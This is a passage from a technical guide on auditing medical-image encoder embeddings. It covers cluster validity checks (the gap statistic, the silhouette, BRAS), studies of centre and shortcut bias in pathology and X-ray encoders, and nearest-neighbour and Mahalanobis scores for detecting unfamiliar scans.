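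**By comparison with structureless data.** The gap statistic asks whether splitting the data helps more than it would if there were no clusters. The auditor generates several reference datasets, usually by drawing points evenly from a box that encloses the real data, and clusters them in the same way. If *W*ₖ is the total squared distance to the centres with k clusters, then

Gap(k) = average of log *W*ₖ over the reference datasets − log *W*ₖ for the real data

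The usual rule is to choose the smallest k for which Gap(k) is at least Gap(k + 1) minus an allowance for random variation between the reference datasets.

This works for the normal distribution above because splitting it into two clusters reduces the total squared distance less than splitting the reference data, which are spread evenly along a line. The split multiplies the total by 0.36 for the normal distribution and by 0.25 for the reference data, so the gap falls by 0.37 (in natural logarithms) and the rule picks one cluster. If the data instead consist of two equal groups centred at −10 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, the split multiplies their total by about 0.01. The gap then rises by 3.2, and the rule rejects a single cluster.

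Points spread evenly through a box are a poor match for embeddings, whose 768 coordinates are correlated. Random normal data with the same mean and covariance as the embeddings, suggested earlier as a control for plots, make a stricter comparison and also work with the silhouette. If the k-means clusters have a silhouette of 0.18 on the hospital's embeddings and between 0.15 and 0.19 on a hundred random datasets, the score is no evidence of clusters. If the random datasets all score below 0.10, the embeddings have some structure beyond their covariance. That structure may not be clusters, since a curved surface or a few extreme outliers could also produce the difference.

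### Clustering images an encoder has never seen

These checks measure only geometry, so whether an encoder's clusters also match categories that people care about has to be tested separately. Lowe and colleagues' later study is the most extensive such test for images. They used encoders trained only on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, to cluster 26 datasets of 1,880 to 100,000 images. The datasets ranged from those close to ImageNet, such as other photographs of everyday objects, to those far from it, such as satellite images, faces and microscope slides.

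Some of the encoders were trained to predict ImageNet categories from labels, and the others were self-supervised, meaning they were trained on the images alone. MoCo-v3 trains an encoder to match altered versions of the same image and tell different images apart, DINO trains one network to predict another's output, VICReg matches altered versions while keeping the embedding's coordinates uncorrelated, and MAE fills in hidden parts of an image. The study used two architectures, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B, but did not test every training method with both.

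Lowe and colleagues compared k-means, agglomerative clustering, HDBSCAN, affinity propagation and spectral clustering, which groups points using a graph of their nearest neighbours. They did not tune anything on the test datasets, but they used the ImageNet categories to choose the settings, gave k-means and spectral clustering the true number of classes, and used labels to score every result with AMI.

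Agglomerative clustering, given the true number of classes, ranked best by a small margin. Across datasets and encoders, the AMI scores of any two algorithms had a correlation of at least 0.93, so the choice of algorithm mattered less than the choice of encoder and data. HDBSCAN ranked last, largely because Lowe and colleagues counted its noise points as a single cluster. It scored best on the points it assigned to clusters, but it often rejected about half of the images as noise. HDBSCAN may therefore suit an auditor looking for a few clear groups, but not one who has to account for every scan.

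For most trained encoders, reducing the embeddings with UMAP before clustering gave the best results, and any number of dimensions from 5 to 200 worked about equally well. Spectral clustering was an exception, since it already includes a similar reduction. Lowe and colleagues recommend UMAP with 50 dimensions, followed by agglomerative clustering with Ward linkage. Judged against the known labels, UMAP helped to recover real categories in these tests, even though it distorts distances.

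### Labels in training help close to home

The table gives AMI for some of the ResNet-50 encoders, averaged over the clustering methods. The last column is for MoCo-v3 after Lowe and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the ImageNet categories.

| Dataset | Trained with labels | MoCo-v3 | DINO | VICReg | MoCo-v3, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
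| ImageNet-O, similar photographs of new categories | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| NABirds, bird species | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Oxford Flowers, flower varieties | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| EuroSAT, satellite images | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| BreakHis, breast tumour slides | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

Training with labels helped on images similar to those in ImageNet, but self-supervised encoders generally did better on images very different from them. Fine-tuning the self-supervised encoder MoCo-v3 with labels raised its score by 0.30 on the photographs similar to ImageNet's and lowered it by 0.08 on both the satellite images and the tumour slides. A hospital that fine-tunes its encoder on one diagnosis might likewise weaken the clusters for conditions it did not label, though the study did not test this.

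MAE's embeddings clustered poorly until the model was fine-tuned, so self-supervision alone does not guarantee useful clusters. On photographs of plants and animals, AMI peaked when the labels were broad biological groupings (class or order) and fell sharply when they were individual species. A low AMI may therefore mean only that the clusters are coarser than the labels.

Each tumour slide has several labels, so the clusters can be compared with each one. For the ResNet-50 version of DINO, AMI was 0.14 for whether the tumour was malignant, 0.22 for its type, and 0.35 for both the microscope's magnification and the identity of the slide. This encoder, the best in the table for these images, therefore grouped them more by how and from whom they were taken than by diagnosis.

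### Backgrounds and house numbers

Lowe and colleagues also tested how much the clusters depended on image backgrounds. They used ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes and versions of each photograph with altered foregrounds and backgrounds. In one version, the object appears on a background from another image of its class, and in another, the background comes from a random image. If the background did not affect the clusters, AMI would be the same for both.

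It fell for every encoder. Among the ResNet-50 encoders, it fell from 0.71 to 0.60 for the one trained with labels, from 0.60 to 0.48 for MoCo-v3, from 0.59 to 0.43 for DINO and from 0.58 to 0.40 for VICReg. Lowe and colleagues describe the self-supervised drops as nearly twice as large as the supervised one, but by these figures they were 1.1 to 1.6 times as large.

The encoders trained with labels also used the background. When the object was blacked out, their clusters matched the classes better than those of the self-supervised encoders (0.47 against 0.30 to 0.35 for ResNet-50). Lowe and colleagues suggest that training with labels teaches an encoder to prioritize the object when both are present, while self-supervised encoders tend to blend the two. DINO with ViT-B was an exception, dropping only from 0.73 to 0.61, and Lowe and colleagues suspect that this combination learns to attend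 to the main object. RAD-DINO also combines a transformer with a method from the DINO family, which is mildly encouraging for our hospital, but a chest X-ray has no background in the same sense.

The clearest mismatch between clusters and labels came from SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers labelled by the central digit. No ResNet-50 encoder averaged an AMI above 0.12 on it. On inspection, the clusters seemed to follow the colour and font of the digits, which is a reasonable way to sort the photographs, and the silhouettes were about as high as for other datasets. In the 2023 version, k-means on one DINO encoder scored similar silhouettes on house numbers (0.36) and bird species (0.34), but the AMI was 0.01 for house numbers and 0.44 for birds.

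### Does the silhouette predict agreement with labels?

Despite this example, Lowe and colleagues conclude that the silhouette can be a good proxy for AMI when there are no labels. They ranked the clusterings from each algorithm, across all datasets and encoders, by silhouette and by AMI, and the two rankings correlated strongly. The correlation was stronger when they computed the silhouette on the UMAP-reduced embeddings.

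The hospital, however, has one dataset and wants to know whether a higher silhouette on it means a better clustering. A correlation across many datasets does not answer this, because even a strong one could come entirely from differences between the datasets. Some form clear groups that match their labels with almost any encoder, and others form unclear groups that match their labels poorly.

The 2023 version gives ordinary rather than rank correlations within each of its ten datasets. For ResNet-50 encoders, the correlation between silhouette and AMI was 0.97 for pictures of clothing, 0.95 for handwritten digits and 0.82 for ImageNet, but only 0.40 for birds, 0.28 for aircraft models and −0.10 for house numbers. The silhouette thus tracked AMI well where the labels described the most obvious differences between images, but poorly where they described finer or less prominent ones. Many medical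 findings are finer or less prominent differences, and without labels the hospital cannot tell whether the silhouette tracks AMI on its own images.

The clustering algorithm also affects the correlation. In the same paper, the correlation across datasets for ResNet-50 was 0.94 with HDBSCAN, 0.61 with k-means and 0.15 with affinity propagation. HDBSCAN's silhouettes were often below zero because it can find long or curved clusters, so comparing its scores with those of k-means would be unfair.

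*Label-free Monitoring of Self-Supervised Learning Progress* (Xu, Lowe and Trappenberg, 2022) followed encoders during training by clustering their embeddings of test images every 20 passes through the training data. According to Lowe and colleagues, this earlier study found the silhouette inconsistent. They note that the embeddings of untrained networks lack the structure that UMAP exploits, and warn that their own, more favourable result may not hold partway through training, while this structure is still forming.

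They tested only encoders trained on ImageNet-1k, and only on images. They expect the findings to apply to other training sets and to text or sound, but have not checked. They did not validate their results clinically, and they caution against using unverified clusters in medicine.

### Failures in single-cell biology

Rautenstrauch and Ohler raise a more fundamental objection, from a field with a problem much like the hospital's. Biologists measure the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells and turn each cell's measurements into an embedding. Cells from different laboratories or donors, called batches, often differ for technical reasons, so integration methods try to remove these batch effects while keeping the differences between cell types. Many researchers use silhouettes to judge whether integration worked, and Rautenstrauch and Ohler found 66 papers in Nature Portfolio journals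 that use them for batch effects.

These researchers compute silhouettes for known groups rather than for clusters found by an algorithm. To check that the embedding preserves biological differences, they treat each cell type as a cluster and look for a high silhouette. To check that batch effects are gone, they treat each batch as a cluster, usually within one cell type, and look for silhouettes near 0, which should mean that the batches overlap. For the batch check, they report the average of 1 − |*s*|, so a perfect score is 1.

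The batch score fails because *b* depends only on the nearest other cluster. Suppose scans with the same diagnosis come from four hospitals. Hospitals A and B overlap completely, as do C and D, but the two pairs are far apart. A scan from A is on average 1 unit from A's other scans, 1 unit from B's, and 10 units from C's and D's. Then *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, so *s* = 0 and the batch score is a perfect 1, despite the large difference between the pairs. In Rautenstrauch and Ohler's simulation of this situation, data with strong batch effects and data with none both scored 0.98.

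The score for cell types relies on another assumption, that good clusters are compact and round. K-means tends to produce such clusters, but a cell type can have any shape, and a batch effect may stretch it or break it into pieces. In one simulation, three very different arrangements of cell types all scored 0.65. In another, three arrangements that separated the cell types equally well scored between 0.77 and 0.93. One embedding can therefore score higher than another just because of the shape of its clusters.

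These problems also appeared in real data. In bone marrow cells from two sites, the batch score favoured embeddings with stronger batch effects. In an atlas of breast cells, it ranked the embeddings in reverse order. It ranked the embeddings of a lung cell atlas correctly, but their scores barely differed. The cell-type score was almost the same for unintegrated and poorly integrated bone marrow data. It ranked the breast embeddings correctly, probably because their cell types were well separated and the batch effects were small.

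Rautenstrauch and Ohler propose replacing the batch score with BRAS, which changes *b* to the mean distance to all cells in other batches and uses cosine distance. In the example with four hospitals, the new *b* is (1 + 10 + 10) / 3 = 7, so *s* rises to 0.86 and the score falls to 0.14, exposing the batch effect. Another option is CiLISI, which measures within each cell type how well the batches mix among a cell's nearest neighbours. To check that biological differences remain, Rautenstrauch and Ohler recommend clustering the cells and comparing the clusters with the cell types by ARI or a related score.

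BRAS and CiLISI ranked all the tested embeddings correctly, but they require a batch and a cell type for every cell. ARI requires cell types, which Rautenstrauch and Ohler also used to choose the clustering resolution. A hospital without diagnosis labels could still check how well scans from different scanners mix in the embedding, since it usually has the scanner on record. If some scanners see sicker patients, though, poor mixing may reflect differences between the patients rather than the scanners.

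### When to trust a silhouette

Rautenstrauch and Ohler do not object to the silhouette's original use, comparing different numbers of clusters in the same embedding when an algorithm has assigned the points. An auditor can rely on it most for this comparison, particularly with k-means or Ward linkage, which tend to produce the compact clusters that score well on the silhouette. The score should still exceed that of structureless data put through the same steps, including any UMAP reduction.

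Comparing two encoders by silhouette is riskier. The correlations Lowe and colleagues found give some support for doing so with photographs, but Rautenstrauch and Ohler's simulations show that differences in cluster shape alone can change the score. If an auditor has even a few hundred labelled scans, comparing the clusters with those labels will probably be a better guide to which encoder captures the diagnosis.

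The average can also obscure large differences between clusters. Suppose 900 scans form a broad group with a silhouette of 0.1 and 100 scans form a tight group with a silhouette of 0.8. The average is only 0.17, a low score, but the small group may be the one the auditor needs to examine. It could reflect a rare condition, a faulty detector or a batch of duplicated files, and the silhouette can't distinguish between these causes.

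## Finding out what the clusters represent

To find out what the scans in a cluster have in common, the auditor has to look at them and compare the clusters with whatever else the hospital has recorded.

### Looking at typical and borderline scans

In a k-means cluster, the most typical scans are those nearest the centre. Borderline scans have a silhouette near 0. An auditor can view ten or twenty of each, with no more than one per patient. Adding some random members helps, because the scans nearest the centre are more alike than the cluster as a whole. Random members are a better choice than central ones when a cluster is long or curved, because it has no useful centre.

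An auditor can draft a description of a cluster from its typical scans, then check it against the borderline ones. Suppose the typical scans in a cluster all show a pacemaker. If scans just outside the cluster also show pacemakers and differ from the members mainly in brightness, then brightness is probably the better description.

People find patterns in almost any set of pictures, so a second person should check the description. Using only the description, that person could sort 20 scans shown in random order, half of them from the cluster. Sorting 18 correctly supports the description, while 11 is about what guessing would produce.

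An accurate description of a cluster may not explain why the encoder placed the scans together. The pacemaker scans, for example, might be grouped because they all come from the cardiology ward's scanner. To test whether the pacemaker matters, the auditor can digitally cover it in several scans, run them through the encoder again and check whether they leave the cluster. Covering the same area in scans without a pacemaker is a useful control, since the patch itself may move the embedding.

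### Testing the clusters against metadata

Hospitals usually record the scanner, ward, date and source of each scan. The auditor can compute the adjusted mutual information (AMI) between the clusters and each of these fields, then use a permutation test to see whether chance could explain the association. This requires no diagnoses, but the audit is no longer purely label-free because the metadata come from outside the embeddings.

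Suppose two scanners each produced 100 scans, and k-means divides the 200 scans into two clusters of 100. The first cluster contains 70 scans from scanner A and 30 from scanner B, and the second contains the reverse. The AMI is 0.12. The auditor now shuffles the scanner labels among the scans, recomputes the AMI, and repeats this 999 times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with an AMI at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffles)

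Shuffling usually leaves between 43 and 57 of scanner A's scans in the first cluster. It almost certainly never produces a split as uneven as 70 to 30, so p is 0.001.

A low p-value shows that an association exists, but not that it is strong. With 50,000 scans, even an AMI of 0.001 would pass the test, so the auditor should report the AMI along with the p-value. An auditor who tests 20 fields unrelated to the clusters should expect about one p-value below 0.05 by chance.

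Several scans of one patient often share both a scanner and a cluster. Shuffling the scanner labels scan by scan makes chance agreement look rarer than it is, so the auditor should keep each patient's scans together when shuffling. If some scanners are used for sicker patients and the hospital has some diagnoses, the auditor can shuffle scanner labels only among scans with the same diagnosis. This tests whether scanner and cluster are still associated after accounting for diagnosis. These tests can only detect factors that someone recorded.

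### Tissue slides that group by medical centre

The best evidence that embeddings can reflect metadata comes from pathology, where laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in different ways. For *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong and colleagues collected 2,000 image patches from five cancer types and five centres, with 100 patches for each of the 20 available combinations. They found each patch's 50 nearest neighbours and calculated a "robustness index", the number of neighbours with the same cancer type divided by the number from the same centre. Virchow2 scored 1.2. All the other encoders, including Phikon-v2 at 0.74, scored below 1, meaning that neighbouring patches shared a centre more often than a cancer type.

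De Jong and colleagues also examined a classifier that labels each patch by a vote of its nearest neighbours. When the classifier used Phikon-v2 and chose the wrong cancer type, the closest neighbour of that wrong type came from the same medical centre as the patch in more than 95% of cases. If the centre had no influence, this would happen in about 20% of cases.

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 20 encoders, 28 tissue classes and 34 centres in a benchmark called PathoROB. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, reports that the encoders' features predicted the source hospital with 88–98% accuracy. One model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue.

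PathoROB uses a revised robustness index. Neighbours that share both class and centre with a sample count in both the numerator and the denominator of the original index, which pulls it towards 1. The revised index is the fraction that share the class among neighbours that share either the class or the centre, but not both. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and encoders trained on more data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692).

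Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, object that the revised index leaves out many patches. In Camelyon, a set of 20,400 patches labelled as tumour or normal, only 10% to 46% of patches had an informative neighbour among their nearest 11, depending on the encoder. Their own measure searches as far out as necessary. For each patch, *d*(class) is the mean distance to the five nearest patches with the same class from other centres, and *d*(centre) is the mean distance to the five nearest patches with a different class from the same centre. Neither includes patches from the same slide. Then

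margin = (*d*(centre) − *d*(class)) / (*d*(centre) + *d*(class))

If *d*(class) is 0.2 and *d*(centre) is 0.3, the margin is 0.2. A negative margin means that the centre outweighs the class.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers using embeddings from each of the 20 pathology encoders predicted tumour or normal with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 0.93–0.99, and the centre with 0.91–1.00. Yet the encoders' median margins ranged from 0.20 to −0.44, and seven were negative. CONCH and Hibou-L both had a balanced accuracy of 0.97 for tumours, but their median margins were 0.20 and −0.44. Only one encoder had a negative median on a second dataset, and none did on a third. Even Virchow2, which tied for the best median on Camelyon, had margins of zero or below for 12.9% of patches.

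Another option is the silhouette of the centre labels, which *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) uses to compare encoders, with lower scores counting as better. Its weakness, which Rautenstrauch and Ohler identified, is that centres that overlap in pairs can score near 0 even if the pairs are far apart.

### Shortcuts in encoders trained without labels

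Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied how such nuisance factors affect classifiers built on the embeddings. They imitated the early COVID-19 pandemic by combining 2,597 older X-rays from patients without the disease, all from one source, with 535 from another source, of which 342 were positive. They trained a classifier on embeddings from PubMedCLIP, an encoder that had learned to match medical images with captions.

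The classifier's balanced accuracy was 88.6%. It classified every test image from the first source correctly, but on the second source its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the negatives as COVID-19, or about ten of 25 images. The exact rate is uncertain with so few images, but the contrast with the first source is large.

Kauffmann and colleagues used a method called BiLRP to find out why two images had similar embeddings. BiLRP works backwards through the encoder, layer by layer, dividing the similarity score among the features that produced it and finally among pairs of regions, one from each image. They found that the embeddings of two COVID-positive X-rays were similar largely because both images had writing on them. BiLRP requires no labels or metadata, so an auditor could apply it to typical members of a cluster.

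Different encoders can encourage different shortcuts. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, represented two garbage trucks as similar partly because both photographs had a logo in the corner. A classifier for eight kinds of truck built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5% accuracy when the researchers added a logo to every image. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learned from images alone, were almost unaffected. But on photographs of fish, both responded to the people holding the fish. On a class-balanced test set of only photographs with people, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. For an encoder trained with labels, it fell only from 86.2% to 84.2%.

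Detectors of unusual inputs had a similar problem. PatchCore looks for manufacturing defects by comparing parts of a photograph with stored embeddings of intact products. Its F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.85 when Kauffmann and colleagues shrank the photographs with a better method that smooths out fine detail. A simpler detector, which compares pixels, missed 4% of defective products before the change and 26% after.

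### Do weak clusters beside high accuracy reveal a shortcut?

Weak clustering by class is not a reliable sign that an accurate classifier relies on a shortcut, because either can occur without the other. On some of Gniewkowski's web-traffic datasets, accuracy is high even though the embeddings cluster poorly by class, as measured by a low ARI.

Suppose one hospital sends 50 scans, 45 of them with pneumonia, and another sends 50 scans, 5 of them with pneumonia. If the clusters follow the hospitals exactly, their ARI with the diagnosis is 0.64, so the shortcut makes the clusters look fairly good. Clusters can also follow the hospital when an accurate probe doesn't need it, as in the two-axis example, where the probe needed only the coordinate for the class.

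Grisi and colleagues provide evidence for a weaker version of the inference. They trained linear probes on data in which centre and class were increasingly correlated, and measured how much accuracy the probes lost on balanced test data. Encoders with higher median margins lost less, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on the three datasets. On centres absent from training, the correlations were 0.64 to 0.85. A probe therefore learns a shortcut more easily from embeddings that group by centre, but only if centre and class are correlated in the training data. Computing the margin requires labels for both class and centre, and ranking the encoders by how accurately a classifier could identify the centre gave almost the same order.

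A more direct test is to evaluate the classifier where the suspected cue cannot help. The hospital can calculate the AUC separately for each scanner, since the classifier cannot use the scanner to tell apart two scans from the same machine. If the AUC is much lower within scanners than overall, the classifier probably uses the scanner or something associated with it. If the cue is visible, the auditor can add it to every image, as Kauffmann and colleagues did with the logo.

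### Other explanations for weak clusters

Weak clusters are common, so they don't point to any one fault. *MAEB* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 50 audio encoders on 30 tasks. LCO-Embedding-Omni-7B ranked first overall and averaged 58.0% on classification with a linear probe trained on eight examples per class. It scored 1.7% on clustering, even though k-means was given the correct number of classes. The clustering score was V-measure, which is high when each cluster contains one class and each class stays in one cluster. The best clustering score among the 30 top-ranked models was 22.7%. The classification and clustering tasks used different recordings, so the gap between the scores does not show how much class information clustering lost on the same data.

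Anyone who knows that a classifier is accurate must have some labels and can use them to investigate why the clusters are weak. Several explanations may be true at once.

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier uses a shortcut | Test it where the cue does not predict the label | Performance falls |
| Labels are finer or coarser than the clusters | Compare the clusters with broader and narrower labels, and vary the number of clusters | Clusters combine whole classes, or classes combine whole clusters |
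| The class lies in low-variance directions | Remove the highest-variance directions and cluster again | Clusters begin to follow the class |
| The algorithm is unsuitable | Run other algorithms on the same embeddings with the same number of clusters | One of them recovers the classes |
| Several groupings are valid | Compare the clusters with other meaningful attributes | Clusters match a different attribute |

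V-measure can be low simply because the labels are finer or coarser than the clusters. For example, if scans show four equally common conditions and each of two clusters contains all the scans of two conditions, V-measure is 67%, even though no condition is split between clusters. A table of clusters against labels makes this pattern obvious.

**Low-variance directions.** Removing the top directions works when a few nuisance factors dominate. If the unwanted variation is spread over hundreds of directions, the auditor can compare a linear probe with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The nearest-neighbour classifier uses distances over all coordinates, so it will do much worse than the probe if the class has little effect on distance. It is also at a disadvantage when classes are very small, so the comparison needs enough examples per class.

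A comparison meant to show whether a clustering algorithm is unsuitable should use the same number of clusters for each algorithm. Otherwise, one may appear better only because it divides the data more finely.

The same items can have several valid groupings. In *CIM-Embed*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) give the example of red and blue wooden cups, which belong together when grouped by material but not by colour. They built 449 grouping tasks from 5,373 products and tested the general-purpose encoder Qwen3-VL 8B. Its clusters had an adjusted Rand index of 0.60 against product categories, but an average of only 0.22 against groups based on the requested attributes. An auditor who had only the attribute labels could wrongly conclude that the embeddings were poorly organised.

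Xu and colleagues then used labelled groups to train the encoder to take a written instruction, such as to group by colour, along with each product's image and text. They tested it on product categories absent from this training. The ARI rose to 0.92 for attributes but fell to 0.25 for categories. They chose HDBSCAN's settings using the test labels, though choosing them on separate product categories gave nearly the same V-measure. Additional training on general categories restored the category clusters and kept the attribute ARI above 0.9. An encoder can therefore support several groupings, but a single set of ordinary embeddings may show only the dominant one.

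### Separating lost information from missing information

Clusters can be weak because clustering lost information that was in the embeddings, or because the embeddings never contained it. *InfoTaxa*, introduced earlier, is an attempt to measure both. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues took 47,260 insects from the BIOSCAN-5M dataset, which pairs each photograph with a DNA barcode (a short sequence that helps identify the species). They reduced the BioCLIP 2 embeddings with UMAP and clustered them with HDBSCAN.

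They measured information in bits, as the uncertainty about an insect's label minus the uncertainty that remained after a prediction, using specimens held out from training. One predictor saw only the cluster number. The other was the probe, which saw the whole embedding. Then

clustering efficiency = information from the cluster number / information from the probe

At species level, the initial uncertainty was 11.80 bits. The cluster number reduced it by 5.09 bits and the probe by 9.64, so the clusters provided 53% as much information as the probe, the figure mentioned earlier. To look for information missing from the image embeddings, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues trained another probe on the image and DNA embeddings together and measured how many bits the DNA added.

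| Label | Number of classes | AMI | Clustering efficiency | Gain from DNA, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 27 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Family | 355 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Genus | 1,819 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.02 |
| Species | 4,363 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.99 |

HDBSCAN found about 97 clusters for 27 orders. Because the order labels were coarser than the clusters, AMI was low, even though a specimen's cluster usually identified its order.

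The species labels were too fine for the minimum cluster size of 100. The largest species had 33 specimens, so no species could form its own cluster. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had also chosen this setting using family labels. Reducing the minimum to 10 and assigning noise points to the nearest cluster raised the species AMI to 0.60 and the efficiency to 0.73. Leiden, an algorithm that groups points in a graph of nearest neighbours, reached an AMI of 0.54 on the same embeddings. Most of its advantage over HDBSCAN disappeared when it produced about as many clusters, so the choice of algorithm was not the main problem.

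Adding DNA reduced the remaining uncertainty from the equivalent of about 4.5 equally likely species to 1.1. Shuffling the DNA among specimens made predictions worse than using the image alone, so the gain did not come just from giving the probe more inputs. But the gain fell to 0.97 bits for species with at least 20 specimens, so some of it may come from the image probe having too few examples rather than from information missing from the embeddings.

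The pattern was different for photographs of 200 bird species. BioCLIP 2's clusters had an AMI of 0.92 and an efficiency of 0.97. Human-annotated visual attributes of the same photographs added no measurable information for six modern encoders, but added 0.39 bits for an older one, ResNet-18.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also tested whether these measurements help with three practical decisions, and found no clear advantage over simpler criteria. For choosing an encoder, the probe's information ranked seven encoders in the same order as their Leiden AMI for genus and species. The number of HDBSCAN clusters, which can be counted without labels, did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.96, compared with only 0.57 for the silhouette.

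Low efficiency can help in deciding whether to try another clustering algorithm, because it predicted the improvement in AMI with a correlation of 0.78. A low original AMI predicted the improvement with a correlation of 0.80 and does not require training a probe.

The third decision was which insects to send for DNA sequencing when the budget covers only a quarter of them. Sequencing all of them would raise species accuracy from 0.67 to 0.99. Choosing insects at random achieved 25% of this improvement, choosing from the families with the largest measured gap between image and DNA achieved 35%, and choosing the insects the image probe was least confident about achieved 54%.

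## Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

Clustering describes the scans a hospital already has. For a new scan, the auditor can compute a score that rises with its distance from the reference set. The score depends on whether that distance is measured to the nearest reference scans, the mean of the whole set, or the means of groups within it.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

The simplest score is the distance from the new embedding *z* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the reference set:

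*r*ₖ(*z*) = ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖

Here *z*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th closest reference embedding and ‖ ‖ means Euclidean length. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scaled every embedding to unit length first and considered this step key to good results.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a method that needs no labels. The auditor runs the reference scans through the encoder, scales the embeddings, and finds each one's distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the others. The auditor then sorts these distances to set a cut-off. With 1,000 reference scans and a tolerance of 5% false alarms, the cut-off is the 950th smallest distance, and any new scan with a larger distance counts as unfamiliar. Scans of the same patient should not count as each other's neighbours, because they would make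 the cut-off too strict for new patients.

Choosing *k* involves a compromise. With *k* = 1, a single faulty scan in the reference set is enough to make similar faults look familiar, but with *k* = 50, newborns may look unfamiliar if the set contains only 20 of them. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and used 50 for a dataset with ten categories and 200 for one with a hundred.

The detector has to keep the whole reference set, which is 38.4 million numbers for 50,000 scans with 768 coordinates each. A mean and a covariance take up only 296,064 numbers.

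### Mahalanobis distance to one mean or several

The global Mahalanobis score uses the mean *μ* and the covariance *Σ* of all the reference embeddings:

*S*(*z*) = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

This is the squared distance, which ranks inputs in the same order as the distance. It equals the squared Euclidean distance from the mean after whitening. A deviation of 2 along one of the uncorrelated directions therefore adds 4 to the score if the variance there is 1, and 400 if it is 0.01. Barkley and colleagues add 0.0001 to the variance in every direction, which keeps directions with almost no variance from producing enormous scores.

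The class-conditional version computes a mean *μ*_c for each class. It then subtracts from every reference embedding the mean of its own class and estimates one shared covariance *Σ*_w from what remains. The score is the distance to the nearest class mean:

*S*(*z*) = minimum over classes *c* of (*z* − *μ*_c)ᵀ *Σ*_w⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*_c)

If the auditor runs k-means first and uses the clusters in place of classes, the same formula works without labels.

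Sun and colleagues compared the nearest-neighbour and class-conditional (Mahalanobis) scores on a classifier trained on ten categories of small photographs. Averaged over five unfamiliar datasets, the FPR95 was 29% for nearest neighbours and 38% for Mahalanobis. Mahalanobis did better on house numbers, where it accepted 9% of the unfamiliar images and nearest neighbours accepted 28%. On photographs of places, Mahalanobis accepted 84% and nearest neighbours 48%.

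### An input between two groups

Suppose the embeddings have one coordinate and the reference set consists of two groups of 1,000 scans, centred at −10 and +10, each with a standard deviation of 1. A new scan at 0 is far from every reference scan.

The overall mean is also 0. The overall variance is 101, of which 100 comes from the distance between the groups and the mean, and 1 from the spread within the groups. The new scan's global score is therefore 0²/101 = 0, the lowest possible, which marks it as the most typical scan. A scan in the exact middle of a group scores 10²/101 = 0.99.

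The table compares the scores at several positions. The neighbour distances are approximate and use the raw coordinate, since scaling it to unit length would leave only its sign.

| Position of the new scan | Global Mahalanobis | Distance to 10th neighbour | Mahalanobis to nearest cluster mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, middle of a group | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 12, edge of a group | 1.43 | 0.09 | 4 |
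| 0, between the groups | 0 | 7.4 | 100 |
| 30, beyond both groups | 8.91 | 17.7 | 400 |

If all the unfamiliar scans lie close to 0, practically every one gets a lower global score than any familiar scan, so the AUROC is about 0. An AUROC of 0 means that the score separates the two kinds of scan perfectly but ranks them in the wrong order. Reversing the score would fix this, but a scan at 30 would then look typical. If half of the unfamiliar scans lie at 0 and half at 30, the AUROC is 0.5, the same as for random guessing, even though neither half overlaps with the familiar scans. A hospital with no known unfamiliar scans cannot compute an AUROC, so it would not notice either problem.

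Clustering the embeddings before scoring the scans corrects the scores. K-means with two clusters puts its centres near −10 and +10, and the variance within the clusters is 1. The scan at 0 then scores 100 and the scan at 30 scores 400, while most familiar scans score below 4.

The fix depends on finding the right groups. If the reference set had a third group of the same size at 40 and the auditor still asked for two clusters, k-means would merge the groups at −10 and +10. The merged cluster's mean would be 0, so a scan at 0 would again get the lowest possible score.

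Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, which makes this failure less likely. Suppose a second coordinate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups, and the new scan has the value 1 there. This coordinate adds 1²/0.01 = 100 to the new scan's global score, but only about 1 to a typical familiar scan's. An unfamiliar input gets a low global score only if it lies close to the mean in every direction where familiar data vary little.

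### One cluster or many

Before today's large encoders, *Is it all a cluster game?* (Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues, 2022) compared using one cluster with using many, across several distances and training methods, on networks trained on small photographs. SimCLR, which learns from images alone, produced embeddings in which the classes overlapped. For these embeddings, a single cluster with Mahalanobis distance worked best in almost every case. For a dataset with 100 categories, the best combination was an ordinary classifier trained with labels, one cluster per class, and cosine similarity.

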